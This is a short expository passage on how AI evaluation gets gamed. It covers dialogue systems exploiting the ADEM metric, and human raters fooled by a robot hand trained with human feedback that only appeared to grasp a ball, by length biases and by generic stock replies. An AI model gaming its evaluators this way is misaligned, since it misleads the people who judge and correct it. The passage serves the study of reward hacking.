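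Understanding seems to protect people from nonsense. Annotators gave low ratings to the responses that scored highest on ADEM, and Deriu and colleagues describe the strategies they found as easy for humans to identify. But human raters can still be gamed. For example, the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball learned to do so from human feedback. Raters also tend to favour short responses in some settings and long ones in others, regardless of content. And a rater who sees only one conversation can understand every word of a stock reply without knowing that the chatbot gives it to everyone.
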